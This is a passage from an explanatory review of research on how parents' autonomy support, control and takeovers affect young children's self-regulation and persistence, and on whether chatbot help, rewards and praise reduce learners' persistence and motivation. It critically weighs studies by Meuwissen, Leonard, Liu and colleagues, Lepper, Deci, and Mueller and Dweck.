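An experiment can test whether changing a parent's behavior changes the child, which these correlations cannot show. Meuwissen (2017) ran one with 128 pairs of parents and three-year-olds, reported in *How Do Parents Affect Preschoolers' Self-Regulation?* and later published as a journal article with Stephanie Carlson. She first watched each pair behave as they normally would. She then randomly assigned the parents to be either highly autonomy-supportive or highly controlling while working on a puzzle with their child, gave them instructions for doing so, and tested the children again afterwards.

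Parents in both groups managed to do as they were asked, which is encouraging for training parents. The children's behaviour also changed, but only during that puzzle. The two groups did not differ on the test afterwards.

A parent's style affects how well a three-year-old regulates herself while the parent is using it. The experiment gives no evidence that one session has a lasting effect, and such an effect would be surprising, since each child had lived with that parent's ordinary habits for three years. Castelo and colleagues cite the journal version as showing that a brief intervention increased children's self-regulation, which a reader could easily take to mean a lasting gain.

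The design is also limited because it compared two extremes without a group of parents behaving as usual, so a difference between the groups could come from support helping, control hurting, or both. It also does not isolate the effect of a parent finishing the puzzle for the child, which other experiments have tested separately.

Settling the matter would take an experiment in which hundreds of parents change their habits for a year or more and researchers track their children's executive function. Nobody seems to have run one, so the long-term claim depends on studies that follow families without intervening.

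### Does the parent shape the child, or the child the parent?

As with the toddlers in Montreal, a researcher who visits a family once cannot tell whether the parent's control or the child's unruliness came first. About three quarters of the studies in Bradshaw's review have this limitation because they relied on a single visit or survey.

*Transactional Linkages Between Parenting Behaviors and Child Executive Functions and Self-Regulation* (Khurana, Leonard and colleagues, 2024) used data from an American study that recruited 1,364 mothers with newborns in 1991 and followed about a thousand of the families until the children were 15. Observers rated the mothers at each stage, using toys when the children were small, drawing and problem-solving tasks when they were older, and a conversation at 15 about something mother and child disagreed on.

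The study's statistical model controls for stable differences between families. Some mothers are always more supportive than others, and some children always have better memories, for reasons that may be unrelated. The model tests whether a child whose mother was more supportive in the early years than her own long-run level later did better than his own long-run level.

Early autonomy support predicted better executive function in the primary school years, including working memory (β = 0.24, p = .021) and inhibitory control, the ability to hold back a response (β = 0.27, p = .008). Before the researchers adjusted for the child's sex and ethnicity, family income and the mother's depression, the β for working memory was 0.53, so the adjustment removed more than half of the apparent effect.

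Autonomy support did not predict any outcome between the primary school years and age 15, and it did not predict mothers' ratings of their children's self-control at any age. This is discouraging for parents of teenagers, although Bradshaw and colleagues cite a three-wave study in which autonomy support and self-regulation each predicted gains in the other.

The children also influenced their mothers. Children with better inhibitory control at five had less hostile mothers later (β = −0.09), and the children of more hostile mothers in turn developed inhibitory control less well. Children with better self-control in primary school had warmer mothers when they were 15. But after adjusting for family circumstances, the researchers did not find that children's abilities changed how much autonomy support they got. This is some evidence against the idea that mothers simply give more autonomy support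 to easier children.

Khurana and colleagues tested 36 paths from parent to child or child to parent over time, and six were statistically significant in the adjusted models. Chance alone would produce about two significant results, so I would not rely on any single number.

Genes are a harder problem, because a mother who is good at waiting and planning will probably find it easier to hold back while her son tries the wrong puzzle piece, and she also passes him half of her genes. Naomi Friedman and colleagues reported in 2008 that, among American twins of about 17, differences in what several executive function tests measure in common were almost entirely heritable. A correlation between parents and their biological children may therefore have little to do with what the parents did. Parenting could still make a difference, since heritability describes a particular population at a particular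 age, and the twins were much older than the children in the puzzle studies. Khurana and colleagues admit that genes could explain some or all of their results, and suggest studying siblings or the children of twins.

Results also depend on who supplies the data. If an unhappy teenager rates both her mother's parenting and her own well-being, her mood will colour both ratings, and they will correlate even if her mother is perfectly reasonable. In Bradshaw's review, psychological control was associated with ill-being when children, mothers or fathers described the parenting. The association was no longer statistically significant when outsiders such as trained observers or teachers described it. The review suggests that outsiders may miss subtle uses of guilt and disappointment that a child would recognise. Another reasonable explanation is that having the same person report on both parenting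 and ill-being inflated the association.

The American study has a similar problem. Researchers observed the mothers, tested the children's self-control, and found links between the mothers' behaviour and the children's scores. When the mothers rated their children's self-control on a form instead, their earlier behaviour no longer predicted the scores. Either mothers are poor judges of self-control, as the researchers suspect, or a child with a supportive parent may do well on laboratory tests without being better at keeping his temper when teased.

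*Reexamining the Cultural Specificity of Controlling and Autonomy-Supportive Parenting* (Xiong, Qin and colleagues, 2022) followed two groups of 825 and 934 children in the United States and China through early adolescence. When children reported that their parents had become more controlling, their emotional and behavioural adjustment later got worse, and when their adjustment got worse, their parents later became more controlling. The study found few effects over time in either direction for autonomy support. Given this and the null result between primary school and age 15, I suspect that much of the 0.34 correlation for adolescents reflects lasting differences between families, or that happy teenagers see their parents more favourably. The case that autonomy support builds executive function is strongest for small children.

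### Chinese and American mothers

In 1991 the psychologists Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama argued that the Western view of people as self-contained fits poorly in cultures that value duty and deference. If so, autonomy support might help only Western children. Defenders of self-determination theory reply that this confuses autonomy with independence, since people can willingly follow advice from someone they trust. In experiments published by Xue-hua Bao and Shui-fong Lam in 2008, Chinese children who felt close to an adult worked about as willingly on a task the adult picked for them as on one they picked themselves.

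In *Let Us Not Throw Out the Baby With the Bathwater*, Soenens, Vansteenkiste and Van Petegem (2015) take a middle position they call "universalism without uniformity". They argue that children everywhere do better when they experience their actions as their own, but that what gives them this experience depends on the child and the culture. For example, one child might enjoy choosing between three after-school clubs, while another might wonder why her mother hasn't found out which is best.

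On average, parenting seems to relate to well-being in similar ways across regions. In Bradshaw's review, the correlation between autonomy support and well-being was 0.34 in Asia, 0.29 in Europe and 0.27 in North America, differences small enough to be due to chance. The correlation between psychological control and ill-being was also nearly the same in these three regions and the Middle East. The reviewers found fewer than five studies each from Africa, South America and Oceania, too few to say much about those regions yet. Most studies comparing the United States and China also relied on children's own reports, a limitation that Cheung, Pomerantz and colleagues (2016) criticised in *Controlling and Autonomy‐Supportive Parenting in the United States and China*.

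The results are less clear-cut when researchers look closely at how mothers and children react to each other. *Maternal autonomy support and intrusive control in the United States and China* (2024) describes 99 American and 101 Chinese mothers who each spent five minutes on a hard puzzle with a child of about four and a half. Native-speaking coders rated the mother and the child every 15 seconds. The researchers could then compare each pair with itself from one moment to the next, so that differences between mothers or between children would not distort the comparison.

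In both China and the United States, when a mother became more intrusive, her child showed less eagerness and confidence in the next 15 seconds. When a child showed more defeat, by getting frustrated or giving up, the mother responded with more autonomy support. Only the Chinese children showed more defeat and negative emotion just after their mothers became more supportive of their autonomy.

The Chinese children may have been less used to this kind of help and seen it as their mother stepping back when they needed her. Or the result may be due to chance. *Maternal autonomy support and control in the United States and China* (Chen, 2020), a dissertation on the same recordings, tested six such effects of mothers on children, and only this one differed between the countries.

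Even if the effect is real, 15 seconds of frustration does not necessarily harm a child. Chen, Wang and Huang (2024), in *Moment-to-Moment Within-Person Associations Between Maternal Autonomy Support and Child Defeat*, followed up on the Chinese children six months later. Those whose mothers had tended to respond to defeat with more support had fewer behaviour problems, such as aggression, even after the researchers controlled for initial problems. However, the children who had shown less defeat after their mothers' support were more helpful and kind to others, so a child's reaction to support seems to matter as well as the support itself. A helper needs to watch those reactions to notice when autonomy support isn't working, but would sometimes give it up too soon if they judged it only by the child's next facial expression.

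Evidence that psychological control does no harm in China is harder to find. In *Chinese Preschool Children's Socioemotional Development*, two- to five-year-olds in mainland China whose mothers used more psychological control had more behaviour problems, though the study found no such link for fathers. *Perceived Social Change, Parental Control, and Family Relations* found no clear relation between psychological control and warmth or conflict in Hong Kong families. It suggests that young children in Chinese families may hear criticism as a sign of concern, and some researchers have argued that Chinese parents use guilt and shame as accepted ways of teaching morals. That could explain the Hong Kong result.

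### Firm limits and permissiveness

Studies of psychological control do not show that rules such as bedtimes are bad for children, because their questionnaires have few questions about rules. They measure whether a mother makes her child feel guilty, goes cold when he disagrees, or insists on changing how he sees things. A mother who sets a strict bedtime but does none of this would get a low score for psychological control.

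Researchers have a separate term, *behavioural control*, for firm and fair rules about what a child does. Bradshaw and colleagues deliberately left it out of their review, and they regard age-appropriate limits as part of good support. The distinction is not always clear, though, because some researchers also count allowing few choices, or putting obedience first, as controlling. By that measure, a parent with many unexplained rules might score as highly controlling without ever using guilt.

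The best evidence that limits differ from control, and that adults can limit children's behavior without reducing their interest in an activity, comes from a 1984 experiment by Richard Koestner and colleagues. Six- and seven-year-olds were asked to paint a picture. One group heard rules about keeping the paints tidy as orders about being good. A second group heard the same limits with a reason and an acknowledgement that it can be fun to slop the paint around. A third group had no limits. Later, when the children were free to do as they liked, the second group painted about as much as the group without limits, while the first group painted less.

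The evidence on combining structure with autonomy support is more limited for self-regulation. In a master's thesis on preschoolers, Kwon (2012) found no overall effect of autonomy support or structure on inhibitory control, and no joint effect. When she grouped the mothers by type, the children of mothers who were high in both did better than those whose mothers were low in both. This is weak evidence at most, because regrouping the same mothers after a null result increases the likelihood of a chance finding.

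Permissiveness means setting few limits and asking little of a child. It can look like autonomy support because both let children decide things, which is why the puzzle coders have a separate laissez-faire scale. Castelo and colleagues give the example of a toddler at breakfast. Offering her two or three cereals is autonomy support, and letting her eat whatever she wants is laissez-faire. She can handle choosing between a few cereals, and her parent has already taken care of what she can't, such as checking that they are nutritious.

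In 1991 Susie Lamborn and colleagues published a survey of about 4,100 American teenagers. Those with permissive parents, who were warm but undemanding, were self-confident, but they used more drugs and alcohol and got into more trouble at school than those whose parents were both warm and firm. Teenagers whose parents were neither warm nor firm did worst. The teenagers described their own parents, so the single-informant problem applies to this study too.

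A parent can also push independence on a child who doesn't want it. In a 2007 study of Belgian adolescents, Soenens and colleagues looked separately at how much parents encouraged their children to manage alone and how much they helped them act on their own values and interests. Only this second kind of support predicted how well the adolescents were doing when the researchers accounted for both.

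## What happens when a helper takes over or interrupts

Meuwissen's experiment compared two styles of parenting, so it could not isolate the effect of an adult finishing a task the child was attempting. The psychologist Julia Leonard and her colleagues tested that effect separately in *Children Persist Less When Adults Take Over* (2021).

In an initial small correlational study (N = 34), children whose parents took over more were less persistent. Takeovers may reduce persistence, but a parent may also finish a puzzle because the child has already wandered off.

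The experiment that followed involved 90 four- and five-year-olds. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Kids Learn the Power of Persistence*, an adult let the children in one group work on a hard block puzzle for ten seconds and then said, "Hmm … this is hard, why don't I just do it for you?" The adult taught a second group by giving hints and asking questions. A third group did no puzzle. Every child then got a wooden box with a toy inside, and the researchers timed how long the child tried to open it. The box could not be opened, so a skilled child could not finish early and look as if she had given up.

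The children whose puzzles the adult had solved spent about half as much time on the box as the others. The taught children did not differ from those who had done no puzzle. The comparison with the no-puzzle group suggests that taking over lowers persistence and teaching leaves it about the same, though with some 30 children in each group, the researchers could have missed a modest benefit from teaching. In a follow-up, presenting the takeover differently did not help.

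Halving a child's effort is a large effect for a few seconds of help. But the helper was a stranger who barely gave the child a chance to try, and the child was given the box immediately afterwards. Nobody knows whether a child whose mother does up her coat every morning becomes less persistent by age ten. Leonard and Shachnai's *Over-engaged parenting and science achievement in early childhood* lists the long-term effects on persistence and achievement among the results still to come.

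Explicit instruction can also make children explore less, as Elizabeth Bonawitz and colleagues found in a 2011 study cited in *The Unintended Negative Consequences of Help in Childhood* (Sierksma and Shutts, 2025). A child who has just learned from an adult what a toy does has less reason to find out what else it does.

### Why children give up after a takeover

There are at least three plausible explanations. A child may conclude that the task is too hard for her, because adults mostly help with hard things. She may expect the adult to step in again, which would make struggling with the box a waste of effort. Or she may have missed the chance to practise building the puzzle and carrying on when stuck, because somebody else built it for her.

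Leonard's experiment is fairly good evidence that losing practice was not why children gave up sooner after a helper took over. The children in the third group had no practice either, and they kept trying as long as the children who had been taught. Practice could still matter a great deal over years, because a child who never gets past the first difficulty never learns from experience that difficulty can pass.

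Conine-Nakano, Marie-Rose and colleagues, in *Young children use offers of help to infer relative task difficulty*, found that young children use help to work out how hard a task is and how competent the person doing it is. Sierksma and Shutts describe studies in which children as young as four watched an adult help one group and not another, and judged the helped group less smart. The children also judged new members of that group less smart, though they had never seen them receive help.

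It is less clear whether children stop trying because they feel incapable. Sierksma and Brummelman (2025), in *Here, Let Me Do It for You*, ran three experiments with 619 Dutch children aged seven to nine, who did pattern puzzles on a computer. After six puzzles, the computer told every child that three answers were right and three wrong, regardless of their actual answers. An hourglass turned for 30 seconds while a researcher supposedly considered whether the child needed help. The child then got, at random, the correct answer, a hint or no help with the seventh puzzle.

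Across the three experiments, children who got help rated their own ability about 0.3 points lower on a six-point scale than children who got none, and rated their need for help 0.7 to 0.8 points higher. The hint lowered their ability ratings about as much as the answer did. In the third experiment, children could choose easy or hard puzzles for their next four, and those who had received either kind of help chose about 0.75 fewer hard puzzles on average than those who had received none. Being given the answer also seems to have embarrassed children, since 26% of those who got it later misreported what help they had received, compared with 5% of those who got no help.

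In the two experiments that measured persistence, these children then faced an unsolvable puzzle, and the helped children kept trying for as long as the others. Sierksma and Brummelman suggest that this is because the helper was not in the room. A child alone with a laptop has nobody to wait for, but a child who has just seen an adult solve a puzzle may stop trying because the adult is still there and could solve the next one.

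If that is right, expecting rescue explains Leonard's result better than feeling incapable does. The failed reframing is weak evidence for the same explanation, since changing what the takeover seemed to imply should have helped if that implication was the cause. However, the four-year-olds may not have believed the reframing. Neither team compared a helper who stayed with one who left, and the two sets of experiments also differed in the children's ages and in how much help they got. The drop in self-rated ability is also uncertain, since it was clear in the first experiment but absent in the second, which took place over Zoom during the pandemic.

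A useful experiment would have an adult take over a puzzle and then, for half the children, leave for good before the box appears. If those children persist normally, the problem is that children expect the adult to step in again. That would be a concern with chatbots, because a chatbot on a child's phone can always do the next problem too.

Not all of this applies to a child who types "just tell me". The Dutch children had not asked for help, and they were told that a researcher had decided they needed it. Requested help may feel quite different, and Sierksma and Brummelman call for experiments on this.

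Takeovers may also affect children who only hear about the result. Wang, Shachnai and Leonard report in *Hidden costs of overparenting* that six- to eight-year-olds feel worse about their own abilities when adults take over for their peers. They attribute this to children believing that a peer succeeded through ability, when a parent did the work. The study did not involve AI, but a pupil who struggles through her own essay while her classmates hand in essays written by ChatGPT could make the same mistake.

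### Stepping in when the child is doing fine

A helper can interfere with a task without finishing it. For example, a mother can ask "What about the blue one?" while her son is already reaching for it.

*Learning to let go* (Obradović, Sulik and Shaffer, 2021) studied this kind of interruption in 102 children aged four to six, each with their main caregiver. The pairs spent two and a half hours in a laboratory at Stanford, where they played, tidied up, learned a new game and discussed a problem. Overall ratings like those in the puzzle studies can be too high for a parent who is generally pleasant, so separate observers coded the parent and the child from video, second by second.

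The researchers then picked out the moments when the child was actively on task, either working alone or leading the activity. For those moments, they measured the ratio of time the parent spent guiding the child to time spent following the child's lead. They called a high ratio *over-engagement*. In an example from Stanford's account of the study, a mother follows her son's lead for 13 seconds, withdraws for 5, then directs him for 35. If he was actively on task throughout, she guided him for 2.7 times as long as she followed him. The researchers counted only well-meant guidance, so harshness could not produce a high ratio.

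Children of over-engaged parents did worse on tests of "hot" executive function, which involves strong feelings or temptation, such as waiting for a treat. Observers also rated these children as less able to regulate their behaviour and emotions during the session. The links remained after the researchers controlled for age, family income, the parent's education and the usual overall ratings of parenting. Over-engagement was unrelated to ratings of the parent's sensitivity, so a warm, attentive parent could still interrupt often.

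Over-engagement was linked with self-regulation only when the child was actively engaged, not when the child was passively engaged. This fits the researchers' explanation that a child leading an activity is practising self-regulation, and a parent who starts to direct it takes over that part of the work. It also makes some rival explanations less likely. For example, if talkative parents simply had less regulated children, the link should have appeared whatever the child was doing.

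Because the study observed families once without intervening, the influence could also run from child to parent. A father whose daughter often loses her temper halfway through a game will learn to step in early, while she still looks fine. Observers would accurately score him as over-engaged and her as poorly regulated. Longitudinal research doesn't settle the direction either. *Bidirectional Relationship between Positive Parenting Behavior and Children's Self-Regulation* cites a 2018 study by Klein and colleagues in which mothers' negative expressions predicted weaker self-control in their children later, and children's self-control predicted fewer negative expressions in their mothers. In the same study, mothers' warmth, limits and scaffolding predicted children's later self-control, but children's self-control didn't predict those behaviors in their mothers.

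Obradović says there is nothing wrong with giving a child tips, and that guidance matters when children are inattentive, breaking rules or only half trying. So a parent or a piece of software would need to know whether the child is on task before deciding to speak.

### Getting parents to step back

Parents take over for many reasons. Some are good, such as being late for school, but some takeovers come from a misjudgement. Leonard and Shachnai report that parents underestimated preschoolers' abilities on 43% of tasks and take over more when they think a child isn't learning much from the process.

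Shachnai, Asaba and colleagues (2025), in *Pointing out learning opportunities reduces overparenting*, tested whether changing that belief changes what parents do. They first asked 77 American parents of four- and five-year-olds about a range of tasks. The parents said they took over less on tasks they saw as bigger chances to learn, which were mostly academic. A mother might therefore hold back during a counting game but put her son's shoes on for him, although putting on shoes also teaches planning, patience and trying again.

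In two further studies with 140 participants, the researchers described getting dressed as a chance to learn. This reduced taking over by about half, whether they called the learning opportunity big or small. Parents apparently needed little persuading that dressing is educational, and may only have needed a reason to wait. Some may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to see and acted accordingly, and parents who hold back in front of a researcher may not do so when they are in a hurry on a weekday morning.

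These studies measured what parents did, so they do not show that the children became more persistent. But they do show that much of parents' taking over is a habit that one sentence can interrupt, at least for a while, by changing the parent's goal from getting the child dressed to letting the child learn to dress. The goal is just as ambiguous whenever someone pastes a fraction problem into a general chatbot, because the person might want the answer or want to learn how to get it.

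### Adults who lose their chatbot

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) is the closest AI parallel to Leonard's experiment. In its three experiments, 1,222 American adults practised a skill with or without a chatbot, and then all of them tried some problems without one.

In the first experiment, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. The researchers randomly gave about half of them GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. They had preloaded it with each problem and its solution, so participants could get the answer just by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning for the last three problems. Anyone could skip a problem by clicking a button, and nobody lost money for wrong answers. Because guessing was as easy as skipping, Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of persistence.

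| Experiment | People analysed | Solved without AI: AI group / control | Skipped without AI: AI group / control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fractions | 305 | 0.57 / 0.74 | 0.20 / 0.11 |
| 2, fractions | 585 | 0.71 / 0.77 | 0.10 / 0.07 (not significant) |
| 3, reading comprehension | 168 | 0.76 / 0.89 | 0.08 / 0.01 |

The first row is less alarming than it looks because it has a selection problem, which Liu and colleagues point out. They dropped anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to remove people who could not do basic fractions. But people in the AI group could pass that test by copying the AI's answers. As a result, the exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group (26%) but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group (3%). The researchers therefore compared a control group without its weakest members to an AI group that still had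 nearly all of its own.

A rough calculation suggests that dropout could explain nearly all of the gap between the groups. Suppose 26% of the AI group would also have dropped out if they had worked alone, and those of them who stayed solved none of the last three problems. The rest of the AI group would then have averaged about 0.75, practically the same as the control group. This is an extreme case, because the weak participants probably solved some problems, but the first experiment cannot rule it out.

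The second experiment fixed this. All 667 participants did three easy fraction problems before anyone got a chatbot, and the researchers used only those problems and an attention check to decide whom to exclude. They lost about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. They also gave the control group a sidebar of solutions participants had already seen, and removed it at the same point as the chatbot, in case the sudden change of screen was upsetting people. The gap between the groups' solve rates shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 but was still statistically significant (p = .019). The difference in skipping was no longer significant (p = .24).

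The reading experiment, which used practice questions for the SAT, a college admissions test, did find more skipping. The researchers also used a question asked beforehand to decide whom to exclude. But it was the smallest of the three experiments, and they counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip. Across the three experiments, there is decent evidence that people do worse after losing the chatbot, but the evidence that they give up more is less consistent than the paper's title suggests.

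Liu and colleagues think the second experiment found no overall difference in skipping because people used the chatbot in different ways. Afterwards, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used it to get answers, 27% for hints or clarifications, and 12% said they had not used it. The answer-seekers solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. The hint-seekers solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as the control group.

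People chose how to use the chatbot, so these results don't establish that hints are safe and answers are harmful. Someone who wants to finish a 15-minute online task as fast as possible will both ask for answers and skip problems later. The groups had similar scores on the three problems at the start, but these may have been too easy to show who was likely to give up on hard ones. People who had the chatbot but didn't use it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the control group. Neither group used a chatbot, so the people who chose not to use it were probably better at fractions, or more willing to work, from the start. The same kind of difference could account for some or all of the gap between people who asked for answers and people who asked for hints. To find out, researchers would have to assign people at random to a chatbot that gives only hints or one that gives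 answers, as some classroom trials of AI tutors have done.

Liu and colleagues propose two mechanisms for the loss of persistence, though their experiments did not measure either. First, when a chatbot finishes a problem in seconds, people may come to expect that speed and find ordinary effort unreasonable. Second, people who never struggle alone don't find out what they can do, so they are poor judges of whether to carry on.

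Lost practice seems enough to explain why people solved fewer problems. The control group had practised on every problem and saw the correct solution whenever they got one wrong. People who copied right answers from GPT-5 missed the practice and most of these corrections. Expecting rescue explains the adults' behaviour less obviously than the four-year-olds', since the chatbot was no longer available and the researchers had asked people not to use another one. The adults had also asked for the answers themselves, so they had little reason to think somebody had judged them incapable. Children and adults might both quit after a takeover, but for largely different reasons.

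### From fifteen minutes to a childhood

Nobody appears to have repeated Liu's experiments with people under 18. The adults had learned fractions years before, so the experiments mostly tested whether they would bother to use an old skill, or could refresh it. A ten-year-old is learning fractions for the first time, so missing the practice could set her back more. She may also have more reason to keep trying than adults paid about three dollars online, because she has tests, a teacher who will notice if she can't do fractions, and possibly some interest in the subject. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the chatbot, so the effect might wear off soon afterward, or it might build up with daily use, as they fear. A 15-minute experiment can't show whether a child would get used to working both with and without AI or gradually stop working without it.

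The closest evidence on minors comes from how long they spend on homework. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) analysed 3.2 million sessions on ALEKS, a maths program from the publisher McGraw Hill, where most of the team works. They compared word problems, which pupils can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require them to move things on the screen. If pupils had simply become quicker or lazier, time on both should have fallen.

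Time on graph problems stayed stable. By autumn 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, time on word problems had fallen relative to graph problems by 31.3% in high school courses and 9.0% in middle school courses. In Grade 5, where pupils are about ten, the researchers could not detect a change (−1.3%, confidence interval −8.8% to +6.7%).

Time spent is a common measure of persistence, but here it seems mostly to reflect older pupils getting answers elsewhere. It cannot show whether they would give up sooner without a chatbot. The study's only evidence of what students can do without one comes from college placement tests, which some students take under supervision and others do not. In the supervised tests, on items that the program assigned at random, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems over the same period (confidence interval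 2% to 44%). If students used to get 70% of such items right, they would now get about 64% right. The study has no data on which students had used AI. In the unsupervised tests, the same odds rose by 85%, presumably because students could use a chatbot during the test.

The age pattern probably reflects which children had access to a chatbot while doing homework. It doesn't show that ten-year-olds are less susceptible to a chatbot's effects, and the Grade 5 figures may change as more children that age start using chatbots for school.

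## How rewards, praise and pressure affect a child's own motivation

Developers of learning software often use points, badges and daily streaks to keep children practising. Unlike a hint, which affects whether a child can do the next fraction problem, a badge changes her reason for doing it, even though she may already have had a good reason.

Psychologists use the term *intrinsic motivation* for doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself. An outside incentive can weaken it by giving a child another explanation for her own behaviour, an effect researchers call *overjustification*. A girl who draws all afternoon without expecting a prize has little reason to doubt that she likes drawing. If her aunt then offers a sticker for every picture, the girl may come to see the stickers as her main reason to draw, and so have less reason to continue when they run out.

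Self-determination theory explains the loss of interest a little differently. A reward weakens a child's interest by pressuring her to do the task, but it can also strengthen her interest by showing her that she is doing well. The overall effect depends on which she notices more, the pressure or the sign that she is doing well. The theory explains the effects of praise, deadlines and reminders in the same way.

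### The felt-tip pens

Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett tested overjustification at a Stanford nursery school in an experiment published in 1973. They put out felt-tip pens during free play, watched who used them, and selected the children most interested in drawing. The final sample was 51 children aged three to five. Each child later went to another room and drew for six minutes. The experimenters had promised some of them a "Good Player" certificate with a gold seal and a ribbon. Others got the same certificate as a surprise afterwards, and the rest got nothing.

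One to two weeks later, the pens were back in the classroom and nobody mentioned certificates. Children who had drawn for a promised certificate spent 8.6% of their free time drawing, compared with 18.1% for those who had got one as a surprise and 16.7% for those who had got none. The surprised children received the same certificate and lost no interest, so the loss of interest in the first group seems to have come from drawing in order to get it.

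Fifty-one children is a small sample, but other researchers have found the same effect with other tasks and rewards. *Extrinsic rewards diminish costly sharing in 3-year-olds* (2016) cites four such replications, and its own experiment extends the result to kindness. Three-year-olds who had received a material reward for sharing equally were later less willing to share when it meant giving up something of their own than those who had received praise or nothing.

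### What the pooled experiments show

In *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001) summarise their 1999 meta-analysis of 128 experiments. The main measure was how much people returned to an activity by choice after the rewards had stopped. Expected tangible rewards reduced this by 0.36 standard deviations (d = −0.36). If both groups follow a bell curve, the average rewarded person returned to the activity about as much as someone at the 36th percentile of the unrewarded group. Tangible rewards included trophies and good-player awards, so digital badges probably count too.

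| What people received | Effect on later free choice (d) | Number of effects | Nearest product feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangible reward, unexpected | 0.01 (not significant) | 9 | Surprise badge |
| Tangible reward promised for working on the task | −0.40 | 55 | Daily streak |
| Tangible reward promised for finishing it | −0.44 | 19 | Badge for completing a unit |
| Reward for doing well, with everyone getting the maximum | −0.15 | 18 | Gold star that every child earns |
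| Reward for doing well, with some getting less | −0.88 | 6 | Leaderboard |
| Praise, college students | 0.43 | 14 | Automatic praise |
| Praise, children | 0.11 (not significant) | 7 | Automatic praise |

The experiments date from 1971 to 1996, so comparisons with current product features are only analogies. Rewards promised for working on a task reduced children's later interest in it about twice as much as college students' (−0.43 against −0.21), and praise helped children less. The loss of interest had not faded in studies that tested children at least a week later.

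Judy Cameron and David Pierce had pooled about 100 experiments in 1994 and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *The Debate About Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation*, Cameron and Pierce (1996) accept only one negative effect, which they call slight and easily avoided. If a teacher promises a tangible reward regardless of how well pupils do, the pupils will like the work as much as before but may spend a little less free time on it. They recommend rewarding good work instead. They also complain that textbooks had turned a conditional finding into a general warning against rewards, and the passages they quote support this.

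Deci and colleagues replied that the 1994 analysis used unsuitable comparison groups, counted some behaviour while the reward was still on offer, and discarded about 20% of the effects as outliers. It also mixed interesting tasks with dull ones. This last problem seems the most important, because a reward can't reduce interest that people never had. In 11 experiments that used both kinds of task, tangible rewards greatly reduced later activity on the interesting tasks (−0.68) but had no significant effect on the dull ones (0.18).

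Cameron, Banko and Pierce (2001), in *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, separated the two kinds of task and still concluded that rewards are not harmful in general. Deci, Ryan and Koestner (2001), in *The pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, replied that the group's fourth meta-analysis appeared to repeat the errors of its first three.

A newer analysis of 142 experiments mostly supports Deci's side. Lehtivuori (2023), in *When do extrinsic rewards undermine intrinsic motivation?*, followed Deci's method and theory, so he isn't neutral. He found an effect of −0.41 for expected rewards. For rewards that depend on doing well, his results partly support each side, since people later spent less time on the task (−0.24) but said they were slightly more interested in it (0.11).

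Both sides of the debate agree that a reward promised just for taking part can reduce the time people later choose to spend on something they enjoy. A daily streak is this kind of reward, because a child can keep it going with one careless exercise a day. The two sides disagree about whether points for correct answers have the same effect.

It is less certain how far this applies to schoolwork. According to *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?*, virtually all the studies used simple tasks such as puzzles and drawing, which are different from a year of maths. *The role of rewards in motivation* argues that a reward can get an unmotivated pupil started, after which she learns enough to become curious and no longer needs it. Once she is curious, the same reward may hinder her. This is a reasonable way to reconcile the two camps, though the paper calls for more research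 on whether motivation changes like this.

The warning about rewards may not hold for some children. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* cites a review of 65 data sets from people with intellectual and developmental disabilities, in which the average effect did not differ from zero. A teacher whose reward chart is helping such a child shouldn't abandon it because of the felt-tip pen study.

### "You must be smart at these"

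Chatbots give a lot of praise. Claudia Mueller and Carol Dweck published the best-known experiments on what to praise, a set of six, in 1998. In one, 128 American fifth-graders solved pattern puzzles, and an experimenter told all of them that they had done very well. She also told some that they must be smart at these problems and others that they must have worked hard. When she asked which kind of problems they wanted next, 67% of the children praised for being smart chose ones that would make them look good, compared with 8% of those praised for effort.

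The children then did a much harder set of problems, and the experimenter told them they had done a lot worse. On a final set as easy as the first, those praised for being smart did worse than they had at the start, while those praised for effort did better. Mueller and Dweck's explanation is that children who judge how clever they are by their successes will judge it by their failures too.

The effect has not held up well in closer replications. Yue Li and Timothy Bates ran versions of the experiment with Chinese children aged 9 to 13 and reported in 2019 that the type of praise had little or no effect on how the children did after failing. The difference in country might matter, but it would be unwise to expect a chatbot to raise children's marks by calling them "hard-working" instead of "smart".

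The evidence on feelings may be somewhat better, and one experiment tested something fairly close to automatic praise. In 2014 Eddie Brummelman and colleagues published a study of 313 Dutch children aged 8 to 13 who played a computer game, supposedly online. A "webmaster" sent some of them "Wow, you're great!" and others "Wow, you did a great job!" Among the children who then lost, those who received the personal praise felt more ashamed, especially if their self-esteem was low.

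Brummelman's team also tested inflated praise. Children aged 8 to 12 copied a Van Gogh painting and got a note, supposedly from a professional painter, that called their drawing either "beautiful" or "incredibly beautiful". After the inflated praise, children with low self-esteem chose easier pictures to copy next, while children with high self-esteem chose harder ones. Adults tend to give the most inflated praise to children with low self-esteem, and a chatbot that calls every attempt incredible will also give it to them.

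Telling an older child "great effort!" after she solves an easy problem like 7 × 8 may lead her to think she is less clever than other pupils. In a 1987 study by George Barker and Sandra Graham, children watched videos of pupils who solved an easy problem. The youngest children thought that a pupil whom the teacher praised was the cleverer one, while 11- and 12-year-olds thought he was the less clever one.

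An AI tutor also usually can't measure how hard a child has tried, because a correct answer looks the same however much work went into it. But if the child types out her method, the tutor can praise that accurately. The ten-year-old with the fractions could learn something from being told, "You checked 13.5 against the question and saw it was too small."

The wording of praise can also add pressure. For example, "You got all six, just as you should" combines praise with a demand. In five experiments that Deci and colleagues pooled, informative praise increased people's interest (d = 0.66) and controlling praise reduced it (d = −0.44). Five experiments is a small number, and Cameron and Pierce had already objected that much of this research lacked a comparison group that received no feedback. The direction of the effects is plausible, but their exact sizes probably won't hold up in further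 studies.

### Approval with conditions

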